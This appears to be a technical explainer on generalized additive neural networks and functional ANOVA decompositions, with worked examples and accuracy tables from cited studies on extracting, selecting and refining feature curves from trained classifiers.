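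The older method is *backfitting*, which updates one curve at a time. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo (2026), in *neuralGAM*, describe a package for the statistical language R that uses it to fit GANNs. For each feature in turn, the algorithm:

1. subtracts the intercept and all the other curves from the outcome, which leaves a partial residual for each case;
2. trains the feature's subnetwork to predict those residuals, for one pass through the data;
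3. centres the resulting curve.

If a patient's blood pressure is 140, the intercept is 129 and the exercise curve currently contributes −2, the age subnetwork must account for the remaining 140 − 129 + 2 = 13. The cycle repeats until the curves hardly change, or for ten rounds by default.

For yes-or-no outcomes, subtraction makes no sense at first, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and the curves are on the logit scale. An outer loop called *local scoring* solves this by replacing each outcome y with a working value, in its standard form

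z = current logit + (y − p) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the current probability. Our patient's working value is −0.6 + 0.646 / 0.229 = 2.2. Backfitting then runs on these values, giving each case a weight of p(1 − p), and the loop recomputes them from the new curves.

Joint training and backfitting fit the same kind of model, so they should produce similar curves when the features are unrelated and there is plenty of data. Under concurvity, the choice of procedure can affect how an effect is split between two curves. Some designs also favour certain curve shapes. For example, IGANN starts with straight lines and bends them gradually.

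Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo tested whether an additive network recovers the true effects, using 30,625 simulated cases with unrelated features and y = 2 + x₁² + 2x₂ + sin x₃ plus noise. The fitted curves followed the parabola, the line and the sine wave well. The mean squared error on test cases was 1.018, but noise with the stated standard deviation of 0.25 accounts for only about 0.06 of that. A spline-based additive model from another package, deepregression, had nearly the same error (1.047), so the noise was probably larger than stated.

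A separate subnetwork for every feature becomes expensive when there are thousands of features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, train one shared network that takes a single number and outputs about 100 *basis functions*, h₁ to h_B. Each feature's curve is a weighted sum of them:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σₖ aᵢₖhₖ(xᵢ)

In a neural basis model, only the weights aᵢₖ are specific to each feature. At the usual network sizes, a neural additive model needs about 6,400 parameters per feature, while a neural basis model needs about 63,000 for the shared network and 100 or so per feature. The two models are about the same size at ten features, and at 2,000 the basis model is almost 50 times smaller. Its curves also vary less between training runs. When Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on California house prices, the curves' average standard deviation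 was 0.99 for the neural additive model and 0.20 for the basis model. This doesn't prove that the basis model's curves are more accurate, since a shared basis could push every run towards the same mistake.

### A GANN as a SENN with restricted coefficients

We can also write a GANN as a SENN with raw features, instead of treating the heights of its curves as concepts. For any centred curve f, at any x other than zero,

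f(x) = θ(x)x, with θ(x) = f(x)/x

Doing this for every curve turns the GANN into β₀ + Σⱼ θⱼ(xⱼ)xⱼ. This is a SENN with a constant offset, where each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature. Any SENN of this form is also a GANN, because each θⱼ(xⱼ)xⱼ is a curve in xⱼ.

The product θ(x)x is zero at x = 0 whatever the coefficient, but a centred curve need not be. For a standardised feature, f(x) = x² − 1 is centred and equals −1 at x = 0. Its coefficient, x − 1/x, grows without limit in magnitude as x approaches zero. Moving the −1 into the intercept leaves x², whose coefficient, x, stays finite near zero. Any curve with a definite slope at zero can be handled the same way, by moving its value at zero into the intercept and setting θ(0) to the slope.

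These coefficients are a poor substitute for the curve. In the blood-pressure classifier, one hour of exercise has a centred contribution, and therefore a coefficient, of +0.4, although an extra hour lowers the logit by 0.6. Shifting the curve to start from zero corrects the coefficient at one hour to −0.6. At four hours, the coefficient is then −0.35 but the slope is only −0.1, because the coefficient is the average slope from zero to four hours.

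With this restriction, a single plot per feature covers every input. The restriction also removes the freedom that let a SENN split x₁x₂ in many ways. If the features can vary freely, we can change one while holding the others fixed. The output then changes by exactly as much as that feature's curve, so the function determines each curve up to a constant, and centring fixes the constant.

The price is that single-feature curves leave out interactions, such as the one between age and exercise in the earlier formula:

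pressure = 110 + 0.5 × age − exercise − 0.02 × age × exercise

If age and exercise are independent and average 50 years and three hours, the closest additive model (in squared error) is

pressure = 113 + 0.44 × age − 2 × exercise

For an 80-year-old who exercises ten hours, the model predicts 128.2, while the original formula gives 124. The model's exercise plot is a straight line that falls by 2 per hour for everyone. The plot describes the model exactly, but in the original formula an hour of exercise lowers the result by 1.8 at age 40 and by 2.6 at age 80.

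### Adding pairs, and choosing which

Subnetworks with two inputs can restore such interactions, but they bring back a little of the SENN's ambiguity, because a pair term can absorb part of either feature's own curve. The formula above has age and exercise slopes of 0.5 and −1 next to its pair term. An identical function is

113 + 0.44 × age − 2 × exercise − 0.02 × (age − 50) × (exercise − 3)

and here the slopes are 0.44 and −2. With independent features, a common convention is that a pair term must average zero along each of its features, which selects the second version. GAMI-Net, for example, has a penalty that discourages overlap between pair terms and single curves.

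The other difficulty is the number of pairs, which rises from 190 for 20 features to 124,750 for 500. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that neural additive models with every pair ran out of memory above about 100 features. Their alternative fixes the number of subnetworks in advance and selects their inputs during training. Each input slot starts with a weighted mixture of all features. Over the first 4,000 training steps, the method sharpens the weights until one feature dominates, and from then on the slot takes only that feature. The final model is therefore additive, even though the early mixtures were not. The formula allows two slots to settle on the same feature, in which case a reader has to add the two curves before plotting them.

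Choosing features during training worked much better than choosing them beforehand. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in which each pixel is a feature, a model with 50 single-feature curves reached 82.0% accuracy when the pixels were chosen during training. It reached only 56.7% with the 50 pixels that were individually most informative about the label, probably because many of them carried the same information. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, also from 2026, instead uses large pretrained models to guide the choice of feature pairs.

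### How much accuracy the restriction costs

Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo predicted late arrivals for 28,573 flights from Newark, using departure delay, air time, temperature and humidity. Their GANN had an AUC of 0.819 on test flights, and an unrestricted multilayer perceptron had 0.838. Deepregression's spline model, which is also additive, had 0.838 too, so leaving out interactions does not seem to explain the GANN's lower AUC. The two additive models also learned different curves for departure delay, the main feature, and at most one of these curves can be right about flights. The GANN's curve levelled off after about 100 minutes, while the spline model's kept rising almost in a straight line to 400.

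Kishimoto and colleagues compared accuracy on six datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. The last column shows XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees and can represent interactions between features freely.

| Dataset | Single-feature curves only | 500 curves and 500 pairs | Multilayer perceptron | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phone sensors (HAR) | 98.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
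| Spoken letters (ISOLET) | 95.3% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| Epsilon | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
| Guillermo | 77.1% | 80.1% | 77.4% | 82.0% |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 (Gisette) | 97.2% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

Single-feature curves came within 0.3 percentage points of the multilayer perceptron on four datasets. On Epsilon and Gisette, plain logistic regression beat every model in the table, so those two datasets are little help in judging curves or interactions. The curves did clearly worse on the clothing images, where a pixel means little without its neighbours, and on Guillermo, where XGBoost was almost five points ahead. Adding feature pairs closed more than half of both gaps. But 500 curves and 500 heat maps are far more than anyone will read, and with 50 of each, accuracy on the clothing images fell back to 86.3%.

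Even with terms for pairs of features, an additive network can be much less accurate than an ordinary neural network. Radenovic and colleagues predicted types of forest cover from 54 features. Their basis model was 73.7% accurate with single-feature curves and 89.1% accurate with all pairs, compared with 96.9% for a multilayer perceptron. Adding every group of three features raised its accuracy to 96.3%, but they consider such terms too hard to visualise to count as interpretable.

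Multilayer perceptrons and XGBoost are also no longer the strongest unrestricted models. *TabPFN-3* (2026) presents a tabular foundation model that, without any tuning, outperformed every competitor on the 51-dataset TabArena benchmark, including tuned XGBoost. The accuracy gap between a GANN and the best available model may therefore be larger than these comparisons suggest.

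## How can feature curves be extracted from an ordinary trained network?

Building a GANN requires choosing which features and pairs of features get a subnetwork, and 24 features give 300 candidates. Lisboa and colleagues choose only after training the source network and decomposing its logit. They call the terms for single features and pairs *partial responses*, and use a lasso to discard most of them.

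Before training, each feature is shifted to a median of 0 and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The training loss penalises large weights, with a separate penalty strength for each feature. Training also adjusts these strengths, so if a feature contributes little to the predictions, its penalty grows and its weights shrink towards zero. This technique, automatic relevance determination, never removes a feature completely, but it should keep the curves of weak features nearly flat.

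They decompose the logit rather than the probability because the logit is close to linear in many useful models and so is easier to estimate from noisy data.

### Splitting the logit

Call the source network's logit f(x) and the number of features d. The *functional ANOVA decomposition* (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance) writes it as

f(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + φ₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

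The formula has one term for every subset of the features, so 24 features give about 17 million terms. To find the term for a subset, we evaluate f with all the other features neutralised, then subtract the terms for every smaller subset contained in it. The last term involves all the features and is defined as the remainder, so the terms must sum to f at every input. Lisboa and colleagues therefore call the formula "not an equation, but an identity".

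There are two common ways to neutralise a feature. The *anchored* version fixes it at a reference value, here the median, which is 0 after standardisation:

- φ₀ = f(0, …, 0)
- φᵢ(xᵢ) = f(0, …, xᵢ, …, 0) − φ₀
- φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(0, …, xᵢ, …, xⱼ, …, 0) − φᵢ(xᵢ) − φⱼ(xⱼ) − φ₀

The papers on partial responses call this the Dirac measure, after a mathematical device that puts all the weight on a single point.

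The *averaged* version, which they call the Lebesgue measure, uses the other features' values in the N training cases. If x₋ᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ stands for case n without feature i, then

- φ₀ = (1/N) Σₙ f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)
- φᵢ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σₙ f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾) − φ₀
- φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1/N) Σₙ f(xᵢ, xⱼ, x₋ᵢⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾) − φᵢ(xᵢ) − φⱼ(xⱼ) − φ₀

To find the height of the age curve at 60, for example, we set everyone's age to 60, keep their other features unchanged, average the network's logits and subtract φ₀. This takes N runs of the network for each point on the curve, compared with one for the anchored version.

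### One logit, two effects

Suppose the source network has learned the logit

f(x) = −1 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has a median of 0 and a mean of 0.5, because a few large values pull the mean up. For the anchored effect of x₁, we set x₂ to 0, which leaves −1 + 2x₁, and subtract φ₀ = −1. The effect is 2x₁.

For the averaged effect, x₂ takes its mean of 0.5, which gives −1 + 2x₁ + 0.5 + 1.5x₁ = −0.5 + 3.5x₁. The average logit is −1 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25, and subtracting it leaves 3.5x₁ − 1.75. The other terms follow in the same way:

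| Term | Anchored | Averaged | Anchored, at (1, 2) | Averaged, at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1 | 1.25 | −1 | 1.25 |
| x₁ | 2x₁ | 3.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 2 | 1.75 |
| x₂ | x₂ | 2.5(x₂ − 0.5) | 2 | 3.75 |
| Pair | 3x₁x₂ | 3(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) | 6 | 2.25 |
| Sum | f(x) | f(x) | 9 | 9 |

Both decompositions are exact at every input, but their plots show different slopes for x₁. The network's actual slope for x₁ is 2 + 3x₂. The anchored plot shows a slope of 2, which is the value for a person with the median x₂, and the averaged plot shows 3.5, the average over everyone. If the first coefficient were −1 instead of 2, the anchored slope would be −1 and the averaged slope +0.5, so the two plots would show effects in opposite directions.

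A feature's effect is defined only once we specify how the other features are handled, for example by fixing them at reference values (anchoring) or averaging over them. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, give general formulas that split a function into one term per subset of features. The terms depend on the operation used to remove each feature. In a purely additive network, the anchored and averaged curves for a feature differ only in height. If their shapes differ, the feature must interact with others in the network.

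Walters and colleagues compared the anchored and averaged versions on records of diabetes tests and German bank loans, and the curves had similar shapes and ranges. But the two versions can give a feature's contribution opposite signs. In an appendix to the doctoral thesis *Partial Responses*, Walters (2025) works through a classifier trained on data with a three-way interaction. For one case, x₁ contributes −13.9 to the logit in the anchored version and +6.4 in the averaged one. The averages cover only three rows of data, so the exact numbers mean little.

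The median is only one possible anchor. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) points out that any anchor gives an exact decomposition, but that with a good one a few terms are enough. Zhang, Choi and Karniadakis, in *Anchor Points Matter in ANOVA Decomposition*, found that the error after dropping terms depends strongly on the anchor. In the example above, anchoring at the mean would reproduce the averaged terms exactly, because the logit is a straight line in each feature when the other stays fixed.

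### What truncation loses

The identity holds only for the complete sum, but Lisboa and colleagues drop every term beyond pairs. They hypothesise that this may even improve the predictions, because data are usually too noisy to estimate higher-order interactions reliably. Whether it does depends on the network. If f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, every anchored term for one or two features is zero, and the truncated model gives the same prediction for every input. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) proves that if a function can be written with low-order terms alone, its anchored decomposition contains no higher-order terms, so dropping them doesn't change the predictions.

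Walters and colleagues tested the hypothesis on simulated cases whose probability was the product of three features. The source network had a test AUC of 0.832, and the truncated models had 0.821 (anchored) and 0.828 (averaged). However, this was an easy test. The logit of a product p = x₇x₈x₉ is

log x₇ + log x₈ + log x₉ − log(1 − p)

Only the last part involves an interaction, and it is small when p is small, which is true of most of these cases. The thesis includes a harder test, in which the boundary between the classes depends on a three-way interaction. The partial responses in that test were extracted from a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores each case by its position relative to a boundary. The SVM's AUC was 0.9998, and the partial responses reached 0.9978 without the three-way remainder and 0.9997 with it.

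Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, directly measured how closely a truncated model matches its source network, which these AUCs don't show. They used a version of the decomposition designed for dependent features. They trained perceptrons on six datasets and calculated how much of the variance in each network's output the low-order terms reproduced. The share ranged from 88% to 99%, with single-feature terms alone on three datasets and pairs included on the other three. Truncation causes only part of the shortfall, because their method also approximates each term with polynomials. On California house prices, it recovered only 94% of the variance of a neural additive model, which has no interactions for truncation to remove.

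Another way to compute a decomposition makes the loss at each order easier to see. Averaging over several features at once normally takes many evaluations of the network, at least 10,000 for five features according to *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024). The paper avoids this by fitting the network's derivative, rather than its output, to the data. For a single feature between 0 and 1, the fitted function is the slope of a network G, so its average is G(1) − G(0). With several features, the fitted function is the mixed partial derivative, the result of differentiating once by each feature. An average over any group of features is then a sum of values at the corners of the input range, with plus and minus signs, and five features require only 32 evaluations.

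They fitted several standard test functions and recorded the error after keeping terms up to a given order:

| Test function | One feature | Up to two | Up to three | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami | 0.0506 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| OTL circuit | 0.0159 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00013 |
| Piston | 0.0394 | 0.0162 | 0.0030 | 0.00017 |

The Ishigami function, sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1x₃⁴ sin x₁, contains one pair interaction and no higher-order ones, so first- and second-order terms are enough. For the piston simulation, stopping at pairs makes the error about 100 times larger.

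Neural-ANOVA can't extract curves directly from an existing network. It requires training a new one, either on the data or on the old network's outputs, and the repeated differentiation limits the method to about ten features. On the seven-feature piston problem, training took 858 seconds, compared with 121 for an ordinary perceptron. The method also gives equal weight to every point in the input range, whether or not any real case lies near it, so its curves show average effects over that range rather than over the data.

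### Choosing terms with the lasso

For P features, truncation leaves P(P + 1)/2 terms besides the constant. The method calculates the value of every term for every training case and uses these values as the columns of a new dataset. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty then predicts the outcome from them:

logit = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢφᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼφᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero. According to the thesis, cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) finds the penalty with the best AUC. The analyst can then choose a stronger penalty if its AUC is within one standard error of the best.

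If β₀ equalled φ₀ and every other coefficient equalled one, this model would be the truncated source network. But the lasso fits the recorded outcomes, not the network's logit, so agreement with the source can be lost a second time if other coefficients predict better or use fewer terms. Walters and colleagues report that the coefficients were close to one in all their models, which suggests that this step lost little agreement for the terms the lasso kept.

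Reweighting can also correct some of the error from truncation. Suppose we drop the pair term from the example and keep only 2x₁ and x₂. With independent features, the best additive approximation to the logit in squared error is −1.75 + 3.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, and multiplying the anchored terms by 1.75 and 2.5 gives exactly these slopes. But a coefficient can only rescale a curve. If the interaction were 3x₁²x₂, its average over x₂ would add a parabola in x₁, which no multiple of 2x₁ can reproduce.

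The lasso kept five of 28 anchored terms on the diabetes data and 12 of 300 on the loan data. A simulation by Walters and colleagues shows how much the selection depends on the source model. They generated outcomes with the probability x₃ + x₄ − 2x₃x₄, a smooth form of "one or the other but not both". When either feature is at its middle value of ½, the probability is ½ and the logit is 0 regardless of the other feature's value, so an anchored decomposition of the true logit contains only the pair term. With nine features, seven of them irrelevant, the lasso kept only that term out of 45 when the source model was a perceptron, but kept 14 terms when it was a support vector machine. The AUCs were 0.672 and 0.671, so the unnecessary terms hardly affected the ranking, but a reader would have 14 plots to interpret instead of one.

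### Are the terms orthogonal?

Lisboa and colleagues justify the selection step by describing the terms as orthogonal, and so they "can be regarded as independent inputs to a later model". Two terms are orthogonal if their product averages to zero, which means they are uncorrelated if each term also averages to zero.

In the anchored version, the claim is only trivially true, because the "average" under the Dirac measure is the value at the anchor. Every term is zero there by construction, so the product of any two terms is also zero. But the lasso uses the actual cases, where the terms can be correlated. In the example above, with standard deviations of 1, the anchored terms 2x₁ and 3x₁x₂ have a correlation of 0.41 even though x₁ and x₂ are independent. *Improving Grid Based Bayesian Methods* (2016) also notes that orthogonality fails for anchored decompositions.

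The averaged terms are orthogonal if the features are independent. If the features are dependent, the averaged effects of x₁ and x₂ in the example are exactly as correlated as the features. The averaged effects also may not average to zero, because the formula combines one case's x₁ with another case's x₂. In the thesis's three-row illustration, the averaged effects of x₁ are 6.4, 5.9 and 0.4.

*The partial response SVM* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumption that features are independent as a limitation. The diabetes data include age and number of pregnancies, which can hardly be independent. The decomposition is still exact when features are dependent, but the lasso chooses somewhat arbitrarily among correlated terms, as it did among the correlated genes.

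Dependence between features also affects what an extracted curve describes, because both versions run the network on combinations of features that may never occur together. In the earlier example, the source network adds 2 to the logit only for people who both smoke and carry a lighter. Suppose 40% of people smoke, and the same 40% carry lighters. The anchored effect of smoking is zero, because the median person has no lighter, and the pair term receives the whole 2. The averaged effect of smoking is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The true effect is 2. Both decompositions describe the network correctly, but they depend on its behaviour for smokers without lighters, for whom it had no data.

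In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a decomposition for dependent features. As Ferrere and colleagues state it, the terms must add up to f, and each term must be orthogonal to every function of a smaller group of its own features. For instance, a pair term for age and exercise must be uncorrelated with every curve in age alone or in exercise alone. The age and exercise curves may still be correlated with each other. All the terms are mutually orthogonal only if the features are independent.

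Hooker's terms are hard to compute. Ferrere and colleagues derive an explicit set of building blocks for continuous features with a bounded range. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives an exact solution for categorical features and applies it to a perceptron trained on images of 784 black or white pixels.

Hooker's decomposition solves the problem of overlapping terms by making the curves depend on correlations in the data, so these curves also need to be read differently. For example, suppose f(x) = x₁x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The anchored and averaged curves are flat, but solving Hooker's conditions gives each feature the U-shaped curve 0.4(x² − 1). When x₁ is far from zero, x₂ tends to be far from zero on the same side, so the product tends to be large. The curve is a good summary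 of how predictions vary across the population, but a poor guide to how the network would respond to a change in x₁ alone. For a person with x₂ = 0, such a change has no effect on the prediction.

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) handles overlap inside the network instead. A typical network's output is a weighted sum of the values in its last hidden layer. For each feature, the method records those values twice, first with only that feature at its real values and the others at a baseline, then the other way round. An *oblique projection* then extracts the part of the predictions that fits the patterns from the feature alone, discarding anything the other features' patterns can reproduce. On a simulated problem with known curves, the method scored 0.989 for reproducing the curves, against 0.966 for a version of SHAP.

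Caicedo and colleagues say that their method avoids the unlikely feature combinations that averaging creates. But an input with one feature at its real value and the rest at a baseline, as in the anchored version, can be just as unlikely. Their method leaves the original network in use and reports an interaction remainder that the curves don't explain, whereas the partial response method drops the remainder and deploys the truncated model.

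### Support vector machines and boosted trees

The decomposition needs only a function to evaluate, so the source doesn't have to be a neural network. For support vector machines, Walters and colleagues first convert the classifier's score into a probability with a small logistic regression and then decompose its logit. They do the same for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and therefore give curves with steps. The table shows test AUCs for each source and for the model that the lasso selected from its terms, before any further training:

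| Source | Diabetes: source | Anchored | Averaged | Loans: source | Anchored | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.819 |
| Support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| Boosted trees | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.881 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.791 |

The test sets were small, and Walters and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models. Still, the model extracted from the support vector machine scored 0.896 on the diabetes data, while the support vector machine itself scored 0.817, so the two must rank the patients quite differently. The extracted model may well be the better predictor, but its curves can't be a faithful account of the support vector machine.

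### Copying the selected terms into a GANN

If the source is a perceptron, the selected anchored terms can become subnetworks without any new fitting. With one hidden layer, the source network's logit is

f(x) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ s(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ are the weights from the features to the hidden units, bⱼ are the units' constants, s is their nonlinear function, and vⱼ and v₀ are the output weights and constant. When every feature except xₖ is at its median of 0, the other weights multiply zero and disappear:

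φₖ(xₖ) = v₀ − f(0) + Σⱼ vⱼ s(wₖⱼxₖ + bⱼ)

A copy of the hidden layer that receives only xₖ therefore computes φₖ. To include the lasso coefficient, we multiply every output weight by βₖ and replace the constant v₀ with βₖ(v₀ − f(0)). The weights into the hidden units stay the same.

A pair needs more than one copy. A hidden layer that receives both xₖ and xₗ computes the joint response

Fₖₗ(xₖ, xₗ) = f(0, …, xₖ, …, xₗ, …, 0) − f(0)

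which still contains both single-feature effects. The pair term is what remains after subtracting them: φₖₗ = Fₖₗ − φₖ − φₗ. Substituting this into the lasso's sum gives

βₖφₖ + βₗφₗ + βₖₗφₖₗ = (βₖ − βₖₗ)φₖ + (βₗ − βₖₗ)φₗ + βₖₗFₖₗ

The right-hand side corresponds to three blocks of hidden units. The first receives only xₖ, the second only xₗ, and the third both. Their output weights are the original ones multiplied by βₖ − βₖₗ, βₗ − βₖₗ and βₖₗ, respectively.

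For the logit in the worked example, suppose the lasso returns coefficients of 1 for both single terms and 0.8 for the pair. At (1, 2) the terms are 2, 2 and 6, and their weighted sum is 2 + 2 + 4.8 = 8.8. The joint response there is 9 − (−1) = 10, so the weighted sum of the three blocks is also 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8.

The single-feature blocks are necessary even if the lasso has dropped both single-feature terms, because they cancel the single-feature effects inside the joint response. In that case, each block has weight −βₖₗ. If a feature belongs to several selected pairs, its single block gets βₖ minus the sum of all its pair coefficients. Adding the lasso's intercept, β₀, completes the network, which then gives the same output as the lasso model for every input. Copying therefore adds no disagreement with the source beyond what truncation and the lasso have already introduced.

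The averaged version has no such shortcut, because averaging over the other features gives each training case its own constant inside s, and an exact copy of one curve would need a separate hidden layer for every case. With 314 patients and ten hidden units, that is 3,140 units for a single curve. Support vector machines and boosted trees have no hidden-layer weights to copy. For these models, Walters and colleagues suggest building a GANN with the selected structure and starting it from random weights or from blocks trained to imitate each curve.

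In the exact copy, the three blocks for a pair start with the same hidden-layer weights. Further training can change each block separately, so the cancellation between them holds only at the start.

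## What does refinement change in the learned curves?

During refinement, gradient descent can change every weight in the GANN, including the hidden-layer weights copied into each block from the source network. The connections between features and blocks stay fixed, so a block that receives only age can't learn anything about exercise, and a feature with no block left after the lasso can't return.

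Lisboa and colleagues continue training on the recorded outcomes, with a penalty on large weights. The source network determines the curves' starting shapes, but the loss has no term for its predictions, so training does not keep the curves close to it. In the thesis, Walters argues that this still differs from fitting a new black box, because the wiring and the starting weights constrain the result, and describes it as fine-tuning "a structured surrogate model".

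Refinement can change the curves because the source network learned each of them alongside other features and higher-order interactions, some of which have since been removed. Suppose the source's logit is x₁ + 0.3x₂, the features are standardised with a correlation of 0.5, and the lasso drops x₂. The best slope for x₁ alone (in squared error) is then 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15, because x₁ now also captures part of x₂'s effect. A lasso coefficient of 1.15 would make this correction without any retraining. But if x₂ tended to be high at both extremes of x₁, the curve for x₁ would need to bend. Refinement could produce that bend, whereas a lasso coefficient only rescales the straight line.

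### How a pair term can turn into two curves

A selected pair term starts as a joint block and two single-feature blocks that cancel each feature's separate effect. In the earlier example, the logit is −1 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂. If the lasso keeps only the pair term, with a coefficient of 1 and an intercept of −1, the joint block computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂, the single-feature blocks subtract 2x₁ and x₂, and 3x₁x₂ remains.

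This network now trains on one case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a positive outcome. The logit is −1 + 3 = 2 and the probability is 0.88, so the error signal is −0.12. To keep the arithmetic short, training adjusts only one overall weight per block, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each weight then rises by 0.012 times the value of its block's function for this case. The three values are 2, 1 and 6.

| Block | Function | Weight before | Weight after |
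|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 2x₁ | −1 | −0.976 |
| x₂ alone | x₂ | −1 | −0.988 |
| Both | 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ | 1 | 1.072 |

The three blocks now add up to about 0.19x₁ + 0.08x₂ + 3.2x₁x₂. A single step has restored two single-feature effects that the lasso had removed. If the data contain two separate effects and no real interaction, further steps can shrink the joint block's weight towards zero while the other blocks learn whatever shapes fit the data. Walters and colleagues point out that retraining can make a pair term insignificant in this way and replace it with one or more single-feature effects.

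The same step also stops the network's blocks from matching the terms of the logit's ANOVA decomposition. In the anchored version, a pair term must be zero whenever either feature is at its median. These three blocks no longer meet that condition, since at x₂ = 0 they add up to 0.19x₁. Plotting their sum as the interaction between x₁ and x₂ would therefore include some of x₁'s own effect.

An extra stage called PRN-Lasso recomputes the terms by decomposing the refined network instead of the source, then runs the lasso on them. In the example, the new terms are 0.19x₁, 0.08x₂ and 3.2x₁x₂, and the lasso might well drop the two small ones. Cutting the decomposition off at pairs loses nothing this time, because the refined network contains no higher-order effects. Only the lasso can change the predictions, by dropping or rescaling terms.

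Lisboa and colleagues treat PRN-Lasso as optional. Walters also considers it unnecessary for interpretability but useful for pruning weak or redundant terms, which makes the model easier to read and less prone to overfitting. The final model can use only features that the refined network used, but their curves may look different, and a feature that was initially part of a pairwise term may end up with its own curve.

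### A pure interaction that two curves can absorb

In a least-squares example, we can calculate exactly how far refinement moves a curve. Suppose the source network has learned f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and a designer cuts the model down to single-feature terms. Both anchored curves are flat, as they were for this product earlier, so the cut model predicts 0 for everyone.

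Now let both curves take any shape and refit them, along with an intercept, to the source's output. The intercept becomes the average of x₁x₂, which is 0.8. The two features play the same role, so their curves have the same form, a(x² − 1). To find a, consider all cases with a given x₁:

- x₂ averages 0.8x₁, so the source's output averages 0.8x₁², which is 0.8(x₁² − 1) above the intercept.
- The other curve, a(x₂² − 1), averages 0.64a(x₁² − 1).
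- The curve for x₁ has to supply the difference, so a = 0.8 − 0.64a.

This gives a = 0.8/1.64 ≈ 0.49. The flat lines have become two U-shaped curves, 0.49(x₁² − 1) and 0.49(x₂² − 1). Their sum accounts for 1.56 of the source's output variance of 1.64, or 95%, although the source is a pure interaction in the anchored decomposition.

A line of algebra explains how this is possible:

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

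Only the last part needs both features at once, and it is small for most cases because strongly correlated features have similar values. The refined model does badly where they differ:

| (x₁, x₂) | Source | Cut model | Refined model | Density relative to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 57% |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 3.73 | 11% |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.4% |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.7% |

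The U-shaped curves describe the refined model exactly but, like Hooker's curves, poorly describe how the source responds when only x₁ changes. When x₂ = 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 increases the refined model's output by almost 2, while the source's output stays at 0. The flat curves were correct about the source in this case but useless for prediction.

The curves bend only because the features are correlated. With independent features, they stay flat and explain none of the variance. At a correlation of 0.5, refitting gives the same curves as Hooker's decomposition did, and they explain 64% of the variance. A real PRN would reach this result differently, because the lasso would discard two flat curves before refinement could bend them. It would more likely keep the pair term, whose single-feature blocks could then develop the U-shapes during training.

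### Accuracy before and after

Walters and colleagues tested refinement on real data and on four simulated tasks, each with nine features of which two or three matter. In one task the logit is the sum of two parabolas, so the class boundary is a circle. In the other three, the probability of a positive outcome follows "one feature or the other but not both", "both features", or the product of three features. The table gives test AUCs for the source network, the lasso model before refinement ("selected"), the PRN ("refined") and PRN-Lasso ("reselected"). The second row for loans comes from Walters's thesis, which has different figures for the same data split.

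| Task | Source | Anchored: selected | Refined | Reselected | Averaged: selected | Refined | Reselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.889 | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| Loans (2023 paper) | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| Loans (2025 thesis) | 0.811 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.815 |
| Circle | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
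| One or the other | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.670 | 0.672 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Both | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.815 |
| Product of three | 0.832 | 0.821 or 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

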